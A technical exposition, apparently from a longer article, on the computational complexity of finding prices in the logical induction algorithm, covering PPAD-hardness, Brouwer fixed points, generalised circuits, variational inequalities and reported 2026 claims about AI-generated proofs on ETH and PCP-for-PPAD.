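| Construction | Assumption | How to generate a hard instance |
|---|---|---|
| Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen | obfuscation and one-way functions are secure | choose a random key and obfuscate S |
| Choudhuri and colleagues | Fiat–Shamir is safe for their protocol, and counting is hard | encode a hard problem, such as inverting a one-way function, as a formula |
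| Lombardi and Vaikuntanathan | repeated squaring and learning with errors are subexponentially hard | choose a random modulus and starting number |
| Jawale and colleagues | learning with errors is subexponentially hard | choose random equations with errors |

Whoever generates an instance may know a shortcut. With obfuscation, anyone who has the key can compute the last signature directly, and with repeated squaring, anyone who knows the prime factors of N has a shortcut. A trader that gave a market such an instance could not keep the shortcut secret, because the market has access to the trader's program. The trader would need instances that stay hard even for someone who sees the random bits used to generate them. Cryptographers have since built such instances from learning with errors and repeated squaring, assuming only that neither problem has a polynomial-time algorithm.

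The strongest available evidence that PPAD problems are hard is that a polynomial-time algorithm for approximate fixed points would break problems that cryptographers have studied for other reasons. This evidence is still conditional on those problems being hard.

### Exponential time

A problem with no polynomial-time algorithm might still be solvable in time n^(log n), which is manageable for moderate n. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2015), in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, conjectured that End-of-the-Line on n-bit strings takes time 2^Ω̃(n), even if the circuits have only about n gates. The tilde means the exponent may be smaller than n by a factor of some power of log n. If the conjecture holds, solving generalised circuits to within some constant error takes nearly exponential time, because the known reduction makes the instance only slightly larger.

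The conjecture also explains why finding approximate equilibria in two-player games takes so long. A known algorithm finds one to constant accuracy in time N^(O(log N)) when each player has N strategies. Babichenko and colleagues translate a circuit with n gates into a game with N ≈ 2^√n strategies per player. Since N^(log₂ N) = 2^(√n·√n) = 2^n, a much faster algorithm for the game would solve the circuit in much less than 2^n time. Their proof needed a stronger conjecture about circuits, but *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* later proved essentially the same bound assuming only the exponential-time conjecture.

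This conjecture is modeled on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that deciding whether a formula with n variables and three variables per clause is satisfiable takes time 2^(cn) for some c > 0. Roughgarden thinks it is far from clear that the PPAD version holds, even if ETH holds and PPAD has no polynomial-time algorithm.

ETH is now in doubt. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI system had proved ETH false and that the proof checker Lean had verified the result, according to The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes an algorithm that counts the satisfying assignments of the kind of formula ETH concerns in subexponential time. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped propose ETH in 1999, are to lead an independent group with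 Ryan Williams that will check and explain the proof.

The consequences for PPAD would depend on the algorithm's exact running time. We can write an End-of-the-Line instance with about n gates as a formula with m variables, where m is at most n times a power of log n. If the algorithm takes time 2^(m^0.9), we can solve End-of-the-Line in roughly 2^(n^0.9) time, and the exponential-time conjecture is false. If it takes 2^(m/log log m), the extra logarithmic factors in m can cancel the speedup, so the conjecture is not refuted. Neither running time would give a polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD.

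Kalai, Paneth and Yang (2020) derived hardness in PPAD from two assumptions. One concerns bilinear groups, which are algebraic structures common in cryptography. The other would follow from the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), and without ETH it would need other support. The results in the table do not assume ETH.

### Letting some gates fail

Babichenko and colleagues also proposed the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, that solving generalised circuits stays PPAD-hard even if a small constant fraction δ of the gates may fail and the rest need only hold to within a constant ε. In their original, stronger version, End-of-the-Line reduces to this relaxed problem with only a slight increase in size. Together with the exponential-time conjecture, the stronger version would imply that satisfying most of the gates to within ε takes nearly exponential time.

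PCP stands for "probabilistically checkable proof". If δ is 1% and more than 1% of the gates fail, a random sample of 500 gates has less than a 0.7% chance of missing every failure. A checker can therefore test a proposed solution by reading a fixed number of values, however large the circuit is.

The conjecture cannot hold for large δ unless PPAD problems are easy. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for every constant ε > 0 and δ > 1/5. It compares two ways of assigning values:

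- Give every constant gate its value and set all other nodes to 0. Every gate with two different non-constant inputs is then satisfied, so only gates with at most one such input can fail.
- Give up on about a quarter of the gates with two such inputs, chosen so that the remaining cycles fall into small groups. Exhaustive search can then satisfy each group in turn.

If more than a fifth of all gates can fail under the first assignment, fewer than four fifths have two non-constant inputs, and a quarter of those is less than a fifth of the total. One of the two assignments therefore fails on at most about a fifth of the gates. The same paper shows that when no gate may fail, the problem is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/6 and can be solved in polynomial time for every constant ε from 1/6 upwards.

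As of October 2026, the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture had a claimed but unconfirmed proof. In April, *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* still described the conjecture as unproven. On 6 October, OpenAI released a manuscript, written by one of its models, that claims to prove the original version with the slight increase in size. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* mentions the manuscript but says that no independent verification is known. The manuscript was one of 722 that OpenAI published that day, and IBTimes' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports OpenAI's warning that proofs without a formal check may contain errors. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026), also from October, still treats the conjecture as an assumption.

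*Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* proves that, for a broad class of Fisher markets, finding prices at some constant level of error is PPAD-hard if and only if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true. In a Fisher market, buyers with fixed budgets buy divisible goods. If each buyer accepts 90% of the best value their budget could buy, up to a tenth of all the money can be spent on any goods. When prices encode the values of a circuit, this spending can make a constant fraction of the gates give wrong outputs.

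### Typical instances and small perturbations

All of this is compatible with fast algorithms for most instances that arise in practice. Path-following methods often take few steps, as they did on the markets that Garg and colleagues generated at random. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Bárány, Vempala and Vetta that random two-player games can be solved in polynomial time on average. The cryptographic instances are also random, but they come from a distribution designed to be hard.

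Smoothed analysis tests whether hard instances stay hard when their numbers change slightly. An adversary chooses an instance, and then a small amount of random noise is added to every number in it. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng used this model to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice. They proved that a version of it runs in expected time polynomial in the problem size and 1/σ, where σ is the size of the noise. Many researchers hoped for a similar result for the Lemke–Howson algorithm, which resembles the simplex method.

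Chen and colleagues showed that any algorithm for finding equilibria of two-player games is unlikely to be fast, even on games whose payoffs have been changed slightly at random. Suppose all payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and each is randomly changed by at most σ. Each strategy's expected payoff then differs by at most σ between the original game and the changed one. So if players use an exact equilibrium of the changed game in the original, neither can gain more than 2σ by switching strategies. If an algorithm were fast on the changed games, we could take any game, add random changes of size 1/n^c for a constant c, and quickly find an equilibrium to within 2/n^c. Finding equilibria this accurately is PPAD-hard when c is large enough, so such an algorithm would give a polynomial-time randomised algorithm for every problem in PPAD.

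This argument leaves open whether larger changes would make the games easy. In 2020, Boodaghians, Brakensiek, Hopkins and Rubinstein proved that the problem remains PPAD-hard, under randomised reductions, even when the size of the changes stays constant as the game grows.

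## What does the published logical induction algorithm do to find its prices?

The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues published tries one list of prices after another until it finds one at which the traders can gain almost nothing. It does not follow paths through simplices or subdivide the cube.

The algorithm has three parts. Budgeter limits how much a trader can lose, TradingFirm adds the budgeted traders together into a single trader, and MarketMaker sets prices against that trader. Each day, TradingFirm produces a formula for the combined demand. All earlier prices are already known, so the only unknowns in the formula are today's prices, which MarketMaker has to find.

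### Combining the traders

The market has to withstand every polynomial-time trader, but no procedure can tell in general whether a program runs in polynomial time. TradingFirm instead lists all pairs of a program and a polynomial f, and treats each pair as a trader. This list includes every polynomial-time trader. Trader k joins on day k, so only n traders are active on day n. On that day, TradingFirm runs each active trader's program for at most f(n) steps. If the program has produced a valid trading rule by then, TradingFirm uses it, and otherwise that trader does nothing for the day.

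A valid rule gives the demand for each sentence as an expressible feature, which is a formula built from prices and rational numbers using addition, multiplication, maximum and the "safe reciprocal" 1/max(1, x), which never divides by zero. These operations are all continuous, so the demand is too.

Budgeter gives each trader a budget of b dollars and scales down any order that could lose more than the trader has left. IssaRice's *Logical inductor construction* gives the example of a trader with $10 whose next order would lose $30 in one possible world and $50 in another. The scaling has to allow for the worse case, so the trader places 10/50 of its order and loses $6 or $10. Adding the traders' demands without these budgets would not work. If one trader gains $1 a day and another loses $3, their sum loses $2 a day, so a market that is safe against the sum may still lose money to the first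 trader forever.

No one knows in advance what budget a successful trader will need. TradingFirm therefore includes a copy of every trader for every whole-number budget, and multiplies the orders of trader k's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b). A copy can lose at most b dollars before this multiplication, so all the copies together can lose at most

Σ b·2^(−k−b) = 2

dollars, where the sum runs over all k and b. If one copy has gained X dollars, TradingFirm has gained at least 2^(−k−b)·X − 2. When X grows without limit, so does TradingFirm's gain, and a market that TradingFirm cannot exploit is therefore safe from every trader on the list.

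MarketMaker keeps TradingFirm's total gain below $1, so X must stay below 3·2^(k+b). For the tenth trader with a budget of $5, this limit is $98,304. For the hundredth trader with a budget of $1, it is about $7.6 × 10^30. A logical inductor can therefore lose enormous sums to a trader late in the list, as long as the losses eventually stop.

### Why a fixed point leaves nothing to gain

Suppose TradingFirm trades d sentences, and let g_i(p) be its demand for sentence i at prices p. A world assigns each sentence a value w_i, which is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. A share costs p_i and pays w_i, so TradingFirm's gain in that world is

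g_1(p)(w_1 − p_1) + … + g_d(p)(w_d − p_d).

MarketMaker's proof of correctness uses the price-correcting map from earlier, which Garrabrant and colleagues call fix:

fix(p)_i = max(0, min(1, p_i + g_i(p))).

At a fixed point p of this map, each sentence falls under one of three cases:

- If g_i(p) = 0, TradingFirm doesn't trade the sentence and gains nothing from it.
- If g_i(p) > 0, then p_i must be 1, because the map would raise any lower price. Since w_i is at most 1, the term g_i(p)(w_i − 1) is at most 0.
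- If g_i(p) < 0, then p_i must be 0, because the map would lower any higher price. Since w_i is at least 0, the term g_i(p)·w_i is at most 0.

Every term is at most 0, so TradingFirm gains nothing in any world.

Garrabrant and colleagues remark that it is odd to add a number of shares to a price. The proof uses only the sign of g_i(p), so adding any positive multiple of the demand would give the same fixed points. But the correction can't depend on the sign alone. IssaRice notes that a map that moves each price up or down by a fixed amount would be discontinuous and could alternate between two prices forever. A correction proportional to the demand shrinks to zero as the demand does, which keeps the map continuous.

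### The tolerance

The exact fixed point may be irrational, so on day n MarketMaker accepts any rational prices at which TradingFirm gains at most 2^(−n) in every world. Such prices always exist because TradingFirm's largest gain over all worlds is a continuous function of the prices and is at most 0 at the exact fixed point. The largest gain therefore stays below 2^(−n) in some region around that point, and this region contains rational prices.

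The daily tolerances add up to

1/2 + 1/4 + … + 2^(−n) = 1 − 2^(−n),

so TradingFirm's total gain stays below $1 however long the market runs. A fixed tolerance of one cent a day would not be enough, because TradingFirm could then gain a cent every day without end.

The proof requires only that the tolerances have a finite sum, so they don't have to shrink as fast as 2^(−n). For example, the market could use a tolerance of 1/(n(n + 1)) on day n. The first n of these tolerances add up to 1 − 1/(n + 1), which is also below 1. On day 100 this tolerance is about 1/10,000, whereas 2^(−100) is about 10^(−30).

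### Trying every list of rational prices

MarketMaker finds acceptable prices by enumerating all finite lists of sentences with rational prices and testing each in turn until one passes. It prices only the sentences that TradingFirm trades, and every other sentence has price 0. The search must eventually stop because at least one list passes.

Suppose the market faces only the trader from earlier that buys 1 − p − p² shares of a single sentence, for which the stable price is about 0.618. If the enumeration orders fractions by denominator, it begins 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4. The following table shows the days on which the search settles on a new price:

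| Day | Tolerance | First price to pass | Trader's largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 3/5 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 0.0156 | 5/8 | 0.0098 |
| 7 | 0.0078 | 8/13 | 0.0023 |
| 9 | 0.0020 | 13/21 | 0.0014 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 21/34 | 0.0003 |

On day 10, the search tests 355 prices before it stops.

Suppose TradingFirm trades ten sentences and has this same demand for each, depending only on that sentence's own price. There are 361 fractions from 0 to 1 with denominators up to 34, and these make about 3.8 × 10^25 lists of ten prices. All of them fail on day 10, because even the best, with every price at 21/34, allows a total gain of about 0.0033, more than three times the tolerance. If the enumeration goes through these lists before trying larger denominators, it will take over a billion years to reach an acceptable list at a billion tests a second.

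This particular problem is easy because the demand for each sentence depends only on that sentence's price, so an algorithm could run the halving search on each sentence separately and finish almost immediately. The enumeration does not use the formula's structure, so its slowness is not evidence that the prices are hard to find.

Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a running time for their algorithm. They call it "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which it enumerates traders and rational numbers. An enumeration could start with a billion lists whose prices are all close to 0, or it could almost immediately reach one that passes the test. The order of the traders matters just as much, because it determines which sentences MarketMaker has to price. If the first million traders never trade, every list passes the test for the first million days.

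Even with a faster search, no computable function could take a theorem and a margin of error and give a day after which the theorem's price is sure to stay within that margin of $1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any logical inductor over a theory, such as ordinary arithmetic, that can describe computer programs. If such a function existed, a program could use it to decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible.

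### Testing a list of prices

The proof that the search is computable uses a procedure that tests each list of prices in every world. Only the truth values of the traded sentences affect the gain, so d traded sentences give 2^d cases to check. With 100 sentences, that is about 10^30 cases for every list.

The definitions imply a much faster test. TradingFirm's gain is a sum with one term for each sentence, and each term depends only on that sentence's truth value. A world can assign truth values in any combination, so we can find the worst case for the market one sentence at a time. If TradingFirm buys a sentence, its gain is largest when the sentence is true, and if it sells the sentence, its gain is largest when the sentence is false. The largest gain over all 2^d cases is therefore

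the sum of g_i(p)·(1 − p_i) over the sentences it buys, plus the sum of |g_i(p)|·p_i over the sentences it sells.

This sum has at most d terms, so with 100 sentences the test needs 100 terms and not 10^30 cases.

The shortcut works because MarketMaker limits the trader's gain even in logically impossible worlds. At prices of 0.2 and 0.8, for example, the earlier trader who compares φ with "not not φ" buys 0.6 shares of φ and sells 0.6 shares of "not not φ". By the formula, the trader's largest gain is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.8 = $0.96, which requires φ to be true and "not not φ" to be false. If the two sentences have the same truth value, as they must, the trader gains only $0.36.

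MarketMaker tests prices against all worlds, including inconsistent ones, so it can choose each sentence's truth value separately. If it tested only consistent worlds, the truth of one sentence could force the truth of another, and it would have to search for the worst consistent combination, which could take exponential time. Testing all worlds is stricter, but it is simpler and faster, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that some prices pass.

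### Searching a grid

One of the grid methods described earlier could replace the enumeration in MarketMaker. These methods return a point with a small residual, so we need to know how small the residual must be for the gain to stay within the tolerance.

Suppose TradingFirm buys sentence i. The map fix raises its price by either g_i(p) or 1 − p_i, whichever is smaller. The largest gain from that sentence is the product of these two numbers. If TradingFirm never trades more than B shares of any sentence, where B is at least 1, neither number exceeds B, so the gain is at most B times the residual. The same bound holds for sales, with p_i in place of 1 − p_i. Adding up the d sentences gives

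largest gain ≤ d·B·ε

at any point with residual at most ε. A residual of 2^(−n)/(dB) is therefore small enough on day n.

A grid search also needs a Lipschitz constant, which an algorithm can calculate from the formula for the demand. Adding two features adds their Lipschitz constants, and taking their maximum keeps the larger constant. The safe reciprocal doesn't increase the constant. If two features have constants L_1 and L_2 and their absolute values never exceed B_1 and B_2, their product has a constant of at most B_1·L_2 + B_2·L_1.

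Consider a market with ten sentences on day 10. Let the demand have Lipschitz constant M = 10, and let the accuracy be ε = 2^(−10). A plain grid search evaluates the demand at (M/(2ε))^10 points, or about 1.2 × 10^37. The number of evaluations in Chen and Deng's divide-and-conquer method grows like

(M/ε)^(d−1) = 10,240^9 ≈ 1.2 × 10^36.

At a billion evaluations a second, this many would take about 4 × 10^19 years. If B = 1, a residual of 2^(−10) guarantees only that the gain is at most ten times the tolerance. Guaranteeing a gain within the tolerance requires a residual ten times smaller, which multiplies the time by a billion.

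These figures ignore constant factors, so they show only roughly how the amount of computation grows. Chen and Deng's upper bound applies only when M/ε exceeds 192d³, which is 192,000 for ten sentences, and here M/ε is only 10,240. Their lower bound rounds down to zero at this size, so it does not rule out a much faster algorithm, even one that can only evaluate the demand.

The cost also rises every day, even if no one trades any new sentences. Halving the tolerance multiplies (M/ε)^(d−1) by 2^(d−1), which is 512 for ten sentences. The following table shows this quantity for ten sentences and M = 10, with ε equal to the day's tolerance:

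| Day | Tolerance 2^(−n) | Tolerance 1/(n(n + 1)) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 × 10^36 | 2.4 × 10^27 |
| 20 | 1.5 × 10^63 | 4.1 × 10^32 |
| 30 | 1.9 × 10^90 | 5.2 × 10^35 |

By day 30, the slower schedule reduces the figure by a factor of more than 10^54 without weakening the guarantee, but the figure still grows exponentially with the number of sentences.

### The cost of budgeting

Budgeter can take exponential time before MarketMaker starts. Unlike MarketMaker, it has to distinguish possible from impossible worlds. Suppose the earlier trader that buys a share of "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents every day has a budget of $1. After two purchases, it would have lost its whole budget in a world where the sentence is false. If Budgeter counted that world, it would stop the trader permanently, even after the deductive process had published the theorem.

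Budgeter therefore counts only worlds in which all the published theorems are true and "and", "or" and "not" have their usual meanings. To check whether a combination of truth values is possible, it tries every assignment of true or false to the basic sentences that make up the published theorems and the traded sentences. With 40 basic sentences, there are about 10^12 assignments.

Probably no method could always do this quickly. Suppose a trader with a budget of $1 has bought two shares of a sentence ψ at 50 cents each. It has used up its budget if ψ is false in some possible world, so Budgeter must determine whether "not ψ" can be true together with the published theorems. Since ψ can be any logical formula, this includes deciding whether a formula is satisfiable, which makes Budgeter's task as defined NP-hard.

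Budgeter also has to handle orders that depend on today's prices, which MarketMaker has not yet found. It can't calculate a single scaling factor, so it writes a formula for one. For each possible world, the formula includes the factor

1/max(1, loss/(b + earlier gains)),

where the loss is what today's order would lose in that world. The trader's order is then multiplied by the smallest of these factors. The number of possible worlds can be exponential in the number of sentences traded so far, and so can the length of the formula.

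The number of copies of each trader adds to this length. A budget larger than anything the trader could have lost so far has no effect, so TradingFirm can merge all the copies with such budgets into one, but it needs a separate copy for every smaller budget. A trader can write an order for 2^n shares in n + 1 binary digits, so its possible losses, and with them the number of copies, can also be exponential in n. Even if MarketMaker could price any formula in time polynomial in its length, the published algorithm could take exponential time, because TradingFirm might need that long just to write the formula.

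## Is finding these prices as hard as finding any Brouwer fixed point?

On day n, MarketMaker needs prices at which TradingFirm gains at most 2^(−n) in every world. Any fixed point of the map fix gives such prices, but that alone does not rule out a quicker way to find them. If MarketMaker must handle every continuous trader, there is no quicker way, because any method that always finds such prices can also find approximate fixed points of any continuous map from the cube to itself.

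### Pricing as a variational inequality

MarketMaker's condition is a case of a problem that mathematicians call a variational inequality. Given a region and a continuous function g that attaches an arrow to each point, the task is to find a point x such that

g_1(x)(x'_1 − x_1) + … + g_d(x)(x'_d − x_d) ≤ 0

for every other point x' of the region. In other words, no move within the region makes progress in the direction of the arrow at x. The approximate version allows a small ε in place of 0.

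For a market, x is the list of prices, g is the demand and x' is a world, so the sum is the trader's gain in that world. A world is a corner of the cube, whereas a variational inequality on the cube lets x' be any point in it. The two conditions are equivalent because the sum is linear in each x'_i and so reaches its maximum at a corner.

Kapron and Samieefar (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory*, proved that finding approximate solutions to variational inequalities is PPAD-complete for a broad class of regions and functions. The proof of hardness is short because finding a Nash equilibrium is a variational inequality problem. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *On the Role of Geometry in Solving Variational Inequalities*, report that the problem is PPAD-complete on a cube even when ε is constant. The proofs for MarketMaker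 below build on results like these and do not quote a theorem about logical inductors.

### A trader whose safe prices are fixed points

Let F be any continuous map of the cube [0,1]^d into itself. Consider a trader that, at prices p, buys F_i(p) − p_i shares of sentence i, or sells if this number is negative. The trader treats F_i(p) as the right price for sentence i.

Suppose the market posts prices p at which this trader gains at most ε in every world. For each sentence, we can choose the truth value that suits the trader:

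- If F_i(p) > p_i, the trader buys, and it gains (F_i(p) − p_i)(1 − p_i) if the sentence is true. Since F_i(p) is at most 1, this is at least (F_i(p) − p_i)².
- If F_i(p) < p_i, the trader sells, and it gains (p_i − F_i(p))·p_i if the sentence is false. Since F_i(p) is at least 0, this is at least (p_i − F_i(p))².

For example, at a price of 0.3 and a target of 0.5, the trader buys 0.2 shares and can gain 0.14, which is more than 0.2² = 0.04.

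MarketMaker's condition covers every combination of truth values, including the one that suits the trader on all sentences at once. Adding up the terms gives

(F_1(p) − p_1)² + … + (F_d(p) − p_d)² ≤ ε.

No single coordinate of F(p) − p can then exceed √ε, so p is a √ε-approximate fixed point of F.

If the trader multiplies its order by K, the same argument bounds the sum of squares by ε/K. So a tolerance of one cent for a trader that orders 100 shares at a time is as strict as a hundredth of a cent for a trader that orders one. The results below limit the trader to one share of each sentence unless stated otherwise.

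### Price-finders that only evaluate the demand

Suppose a price-finder learns about the demand only by asking what the trader would buy at chosen prices. Each answer takes one evaluation of F, so a price-finder that makes N queries finds a √ε-approximate fixed point of F with N evaluations. The lower bounds in the black-box model, which require no unproved assumption, therefore apply to price-finders too. For some constant tolerance, every price-finder of this kind needs 2^Ω(d) evaluations in the worst case, even if it uses randomness.

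Pricing takes exponentially many evaluations even if the gain allowed to the trader grows in proportion to the number of sentences, d. Rubinstein's lower bound applies when only the root mean square of the residual must be below some constant r. If the trader's gain is at most r²·d, the squares of the residual's coordinates average at most r², so the root mean square is at most r.

For a fixed number of sentences d, Chen and Deng's lower bound, with their accuracy set to √ε, implies that the number of evaluations must grow like (M/√ε)^(d−1) as the tolerance ε shrinks. For ten sentences, halving ε multiplies this lower bound by 2^4.5, or about 23, while the upper bound for their divide-and-conquer method grows by a factor of 2^9, or 512. This wide gap comes from the square root. If a trader orders 1/ε times as many shares, its gain forces a residual of at most ε, which raises the factor in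 the lower bound to 512 as well.

Most of the functions in these lower bounds have no short formula, but a polynomial-time trader can only write a formula of polynomial length. To show that pricing is hard against such traders, we have to count computing time.

### One sentence for each gate

Generalised circuits provide maps with short formulas. Each node of the circuit gets one sentence, and F_i(p) is the value that node i should have if the other nodes' values are the prices of their sentences. The three-gate circuit from earlier sets c to 1, b to c − a and a to b/2. The matching trader orders 1 − p_c shares of the sentence for c, p_c − p_a − p_b of the sentence for b (as long as p_c is at least p_a) and p_b/2 − p_a of the sentence for a. It stops trading only when these prices are $1, 66.7 cents and 33.3 cents respectively, which solve the circuit.

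A trader has to state its demand as an expressible feature, so every gate needs a continuous formula. Addition, subtraction and multiplication by a constant are immediate, with maximum and minimum to keep results between 0 and 1. A compare gate should output 1 if u < v − ε and 0 if u > v + ε, so the trader can use the ramp

(v − u + ε)/(2ε), cut off at 0 and 1.

The logic gates work in the same way. For example, an AND gate can take the smaller of its two inputs and stretch it so that values up to ε become 0 and values from 1 − ε become 1.

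If the trader's gain is at most 2^(−7), or about 0.8 cents, every price is within √(2^(−7)) ≈ 0.088 of its gate's output, so the prices solve the circuit to within that error. Deligkas and colleagues proved that solving generalised circuits is PPAD-hard for every error below 0.1, so finding the prices is PPAD-hard too. This argument uses a constant tolerance, so finding the prices would remain hard even if the market kept the tolerance of day 7 forever instead of shrinking it as 2^(−n).

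### A tolerance of almost 25 cents

The limit of 0.1 reflects the errors that a generalised circuit allows at every gate, including the gates that check other gates' values. The market can evaluate a trader's formula exactly, so the only errors are in the posted prices. A reduction from Pure-Circuit can therefore allow a much larger tolerance.

Anagnostides and colleagues turn Pure-Circuit's two kinds of gate into ramps and prove that any point with a residual of at most 1/32 gives a solution to Pure-Circuit. For a trader that uses their map, the corresponding tolerance is (1/32)² = 2^(−10), which is MarketMaker's tolerance on day 10.

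Steeper ramps do better. Choose any r below 1/2, and read a price of at most r as 0, a price of at least 1 − r as 1, and anything in between as garbage. The trader uses these target prices:

| Sentence | Target price |
|---|---|
| Output of NOR | 1 while both input prices are at most r; falls to 0 as the larger one rises to 1 − r |
| First output of PURIFY | rises from 0 to 1 as the input price goes from r to 1/2 |
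| Second output of PURIFY | rises from 0 to 1 as the input price goes from 1/2 to 1 − r |

Suppose every price is within r of its target. If both inputs of a NOR gate stand for 0, the target is 1 and the posted price is at least 1 − r, which stands for 1. If either input stands for 1, the target is 0 and the posted price stands for 0. If the input of a PURIFY gate stands for 0 or 1, both targets equal that value. If the input is garbage, the second target is 0 when the input price is at most 1/2, and the first target is 1 when it is higher. So at least one output is a clear 0 or 1, as the gate requires.

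So prices at which the trader gains at most r² solve Pure-Circuit. Since r can be any constant below 1/2, the price-finding step is PPAD-hard for every constant tolerance below 25 cents, against a trader that never orders more than one share of any sentence. For example, when r = 0.4, the tolerance is 16 cents and no ramp has a slope above 10.

The trader can raise this limit by running several copies of the circuit on separate sentences. If it gains less than m/4 dollars in total from m copies, it gains less than 25 cents from at least one of them, and the prices in that copy solve the circuit. For example, 1,000 copies of a circuit with 1,000 nodes cover a million sentences, and any prices that hold the trader's total gain under $250 contain a solution to the circuit. The number of copies can be any fixed power of the circuit's size, so the problem stays PPAD-hard for tolerances that grow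 almost as fast as the number of sentences.

Copying can't quite reach a constant loss per sentence, because the number of copies would have to grow as fast as the total number of sentences. The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture would imply hardness in this case. Suppose the market may lose a tenth of a cent per sentence and r is 0.4. Each sentence whose price is more than r from its target adds at least r² = 0.16 dollars to the trader's possible gain, so at most about 0.6% of the sentences can be this far off. Each gate has at most two outputs, so at most about 1.3% of the gates fail. If the conjecture is true, the problem stays PPAD-hard even when some small constant fraction of the gates may fail, so pricing is hard even for a market that may lose some constant amount per sentence.

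### Linear demand is hard enough

In the earlier example of a trader whose demand drives prices away from their fixed point, the market could find that point by setting two linear formulas to zero and solving them. This worked because the solution lay inside the square. With many sentences, some stable prices can be $0 or $1, and the trader may still want to buy or sell at those prices.

For example, a trader might buy p_u − 0.3 shares of a sentence w, regardless of w's own price p_w. If p_u is 0.5, the trader buys 0.2 shares and can gain 0.2·(1 − p_w). To keep that gain within a tolerance of one cent, the market has to set p_w to at least 0.95. If p_u is 0.1, the trader sells 0.2 shares, and p_w can be at most 0.05. Because prices must stay between 0 and 1, this linear demand acts as a compare gate, making the safe price of w jump from near 0 to near 1 as p_u passes 0.3.

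If we know which sentences are priced at $0, which at $1 and which in between, we can find the prices by solving linear equations. But with 20 sentences, there are 3^20 possible combinations, or about 3.5 billion.

Polymatrix games show that there is probably no general shortcut. Suppose each player has two actions, and player i chooses the first with probability p_i. The first action's payoff minus the second's is a linear function of the other players' probabilities. Let p_i also be the price of sentence i, and let a trader order a number of shares equal to this difference. If the difference is 0.2 and p_i is 0.7, the player would gain 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 by always choosing the first action, and the trader gains the same amount if the sentence is true. In general, the trader's largest gain on a sentence equals the player's largest gain from switching. Prices that limit the trader's total gain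 to ε are therefore an equilibrium in which no player can gain more than ε by switching. With payoffs between 0 and 1, Deligkas and colleagues prove that finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard for every ε below 0.088, so pricing against linear demand is also hard at any tolerance below 8.8 cents.

Anagnostides and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for linear functions when x must stay inside a ball instead of a cube. At a solution on the ball's surface, the arrow g(x) equals λx for some number λ, so the algorithm can search for λ by repeated halving. A cube has a separate pair of limits for each sentence, and no single number describes which limits a solution touches. For quadratic functions, the problem is PPAD-complete on the ball too, though the proof requires the allowed error to shrink as the number of dimensions grows.

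### From prices back to fixed points

PPAD-hardness gives a lower limit on the difficulty. For an upper limit, we need to show that pricing is no harder than finding approximate fixed points. We already have most of the argument, because any point where fix has a small enough residual keeps the trader's gain within the tolerance.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove membership in PPAD along these lines. Their map moves x by g(x) and then takes the nearest point of the region. On the cube [0,1]^d, this map is exactly fix. The proof requires that a computer can approximate g quickly and that g is not too steep.

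Expressible features can violate both requirements. Garrabrant and colleagues let a trader write its demand as a series of lines, each of which can use the results of earlier ones. One of their examples defines v_2 as v_1·v_1. A trader can continue in this way, starting from v_1 = 2 and squaring each result to get the next. After n squarings, it has written only about n lines, but the last number is

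K = 2^(2^n).

Suppose it orders K·(1 − p − p²) shares of one sentence on day n. The stable price is about 0.618, as in the earlier example without K. This price is irrational, so the market has to post a nearby fraction a/q. Then

1 − p − p² = (q² − aq − a²)/q².

The numerator is a whole number, and it can't be 0, because no fraction solves the equation. The trader therefore orders at least K/q² shares. From the second day on, ordering a whole share would let the trader gain more than the tolerance, so K/q² must be less than 1. This means q is greater than √K, which equals 2^(2^(n−1)). On day 40, writing down a single price would take more than 500 billion binary digits.

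Against this trader, no algorithm can find the prices in polynomial time, whether or not PPAD problems are hard. The search is easy, since each evaluation in a binary search yields one more digit. The difficulty comes only from the number of digits, and it would disappear if the market could post the price as a formula or if traders could not write such large numbers.

Budgeter does not remove it. Suppose the trader can still afford to lose 50 cents. Away from 0.618, Budgeter cuts the trader's order to at most a few shares, but the smaller order could still gain more than 30 cents. Once the tolerance is small compared with the trader's weight in TradingFirm, the market has to set a price so close to 0.618 that the budget no longer limits the order.

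Anagnostides and colleagues avoid such numbers by considering only "well-behaved" circuits, where only a limited number of multiplications of variables can follow one another. In a circuit with a million gates, a chain can contain about 20 such multiplications, so repeated squaring cannot raise a variable to a power higher than about a million. A market could place the same limit on its traders. Their theorem does not include the safe reciprocal, but adding it causes no difficulty because a computer can approximate it quickly and it never increases steepness. For traders within this limit, the price-finding step is in PPAD at every tolerance down to 2^(−n). It is also PPAD-complete at constant tolerances, since the hard traders above don't use long chains of multiplications.

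### The traders that the algorithm meets

MarketMaker has to price any trader it receives, so these results apply to it as a subroutine. But in the published algorithm it receives only one trader a day, TradingFirm's weighted sum of the traders on its list. A hard trader on the list does not necessarily make that sum hard to price.

The weights and budgets turn out to matter little. Take the tenth trader on the list, and suppose it uses the Pure-Circuit orders on 1,000 sentences that no one else trades. Its copy with a budget of $1 has a weight of 2^(−11). Its order could lose up to $1,000, so if the copy has at least 50 cents left, Budgeter scales the order down by a factor of at most 2,000. The factor is the same for all 1,000 sentences, so it doesn't change where the trader stops trading. MarketMaker's condition then gives

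(F_1(p) − p_1)² + … + (F_d(p) − p_d)² ≤ 2,000·2^(11−n).

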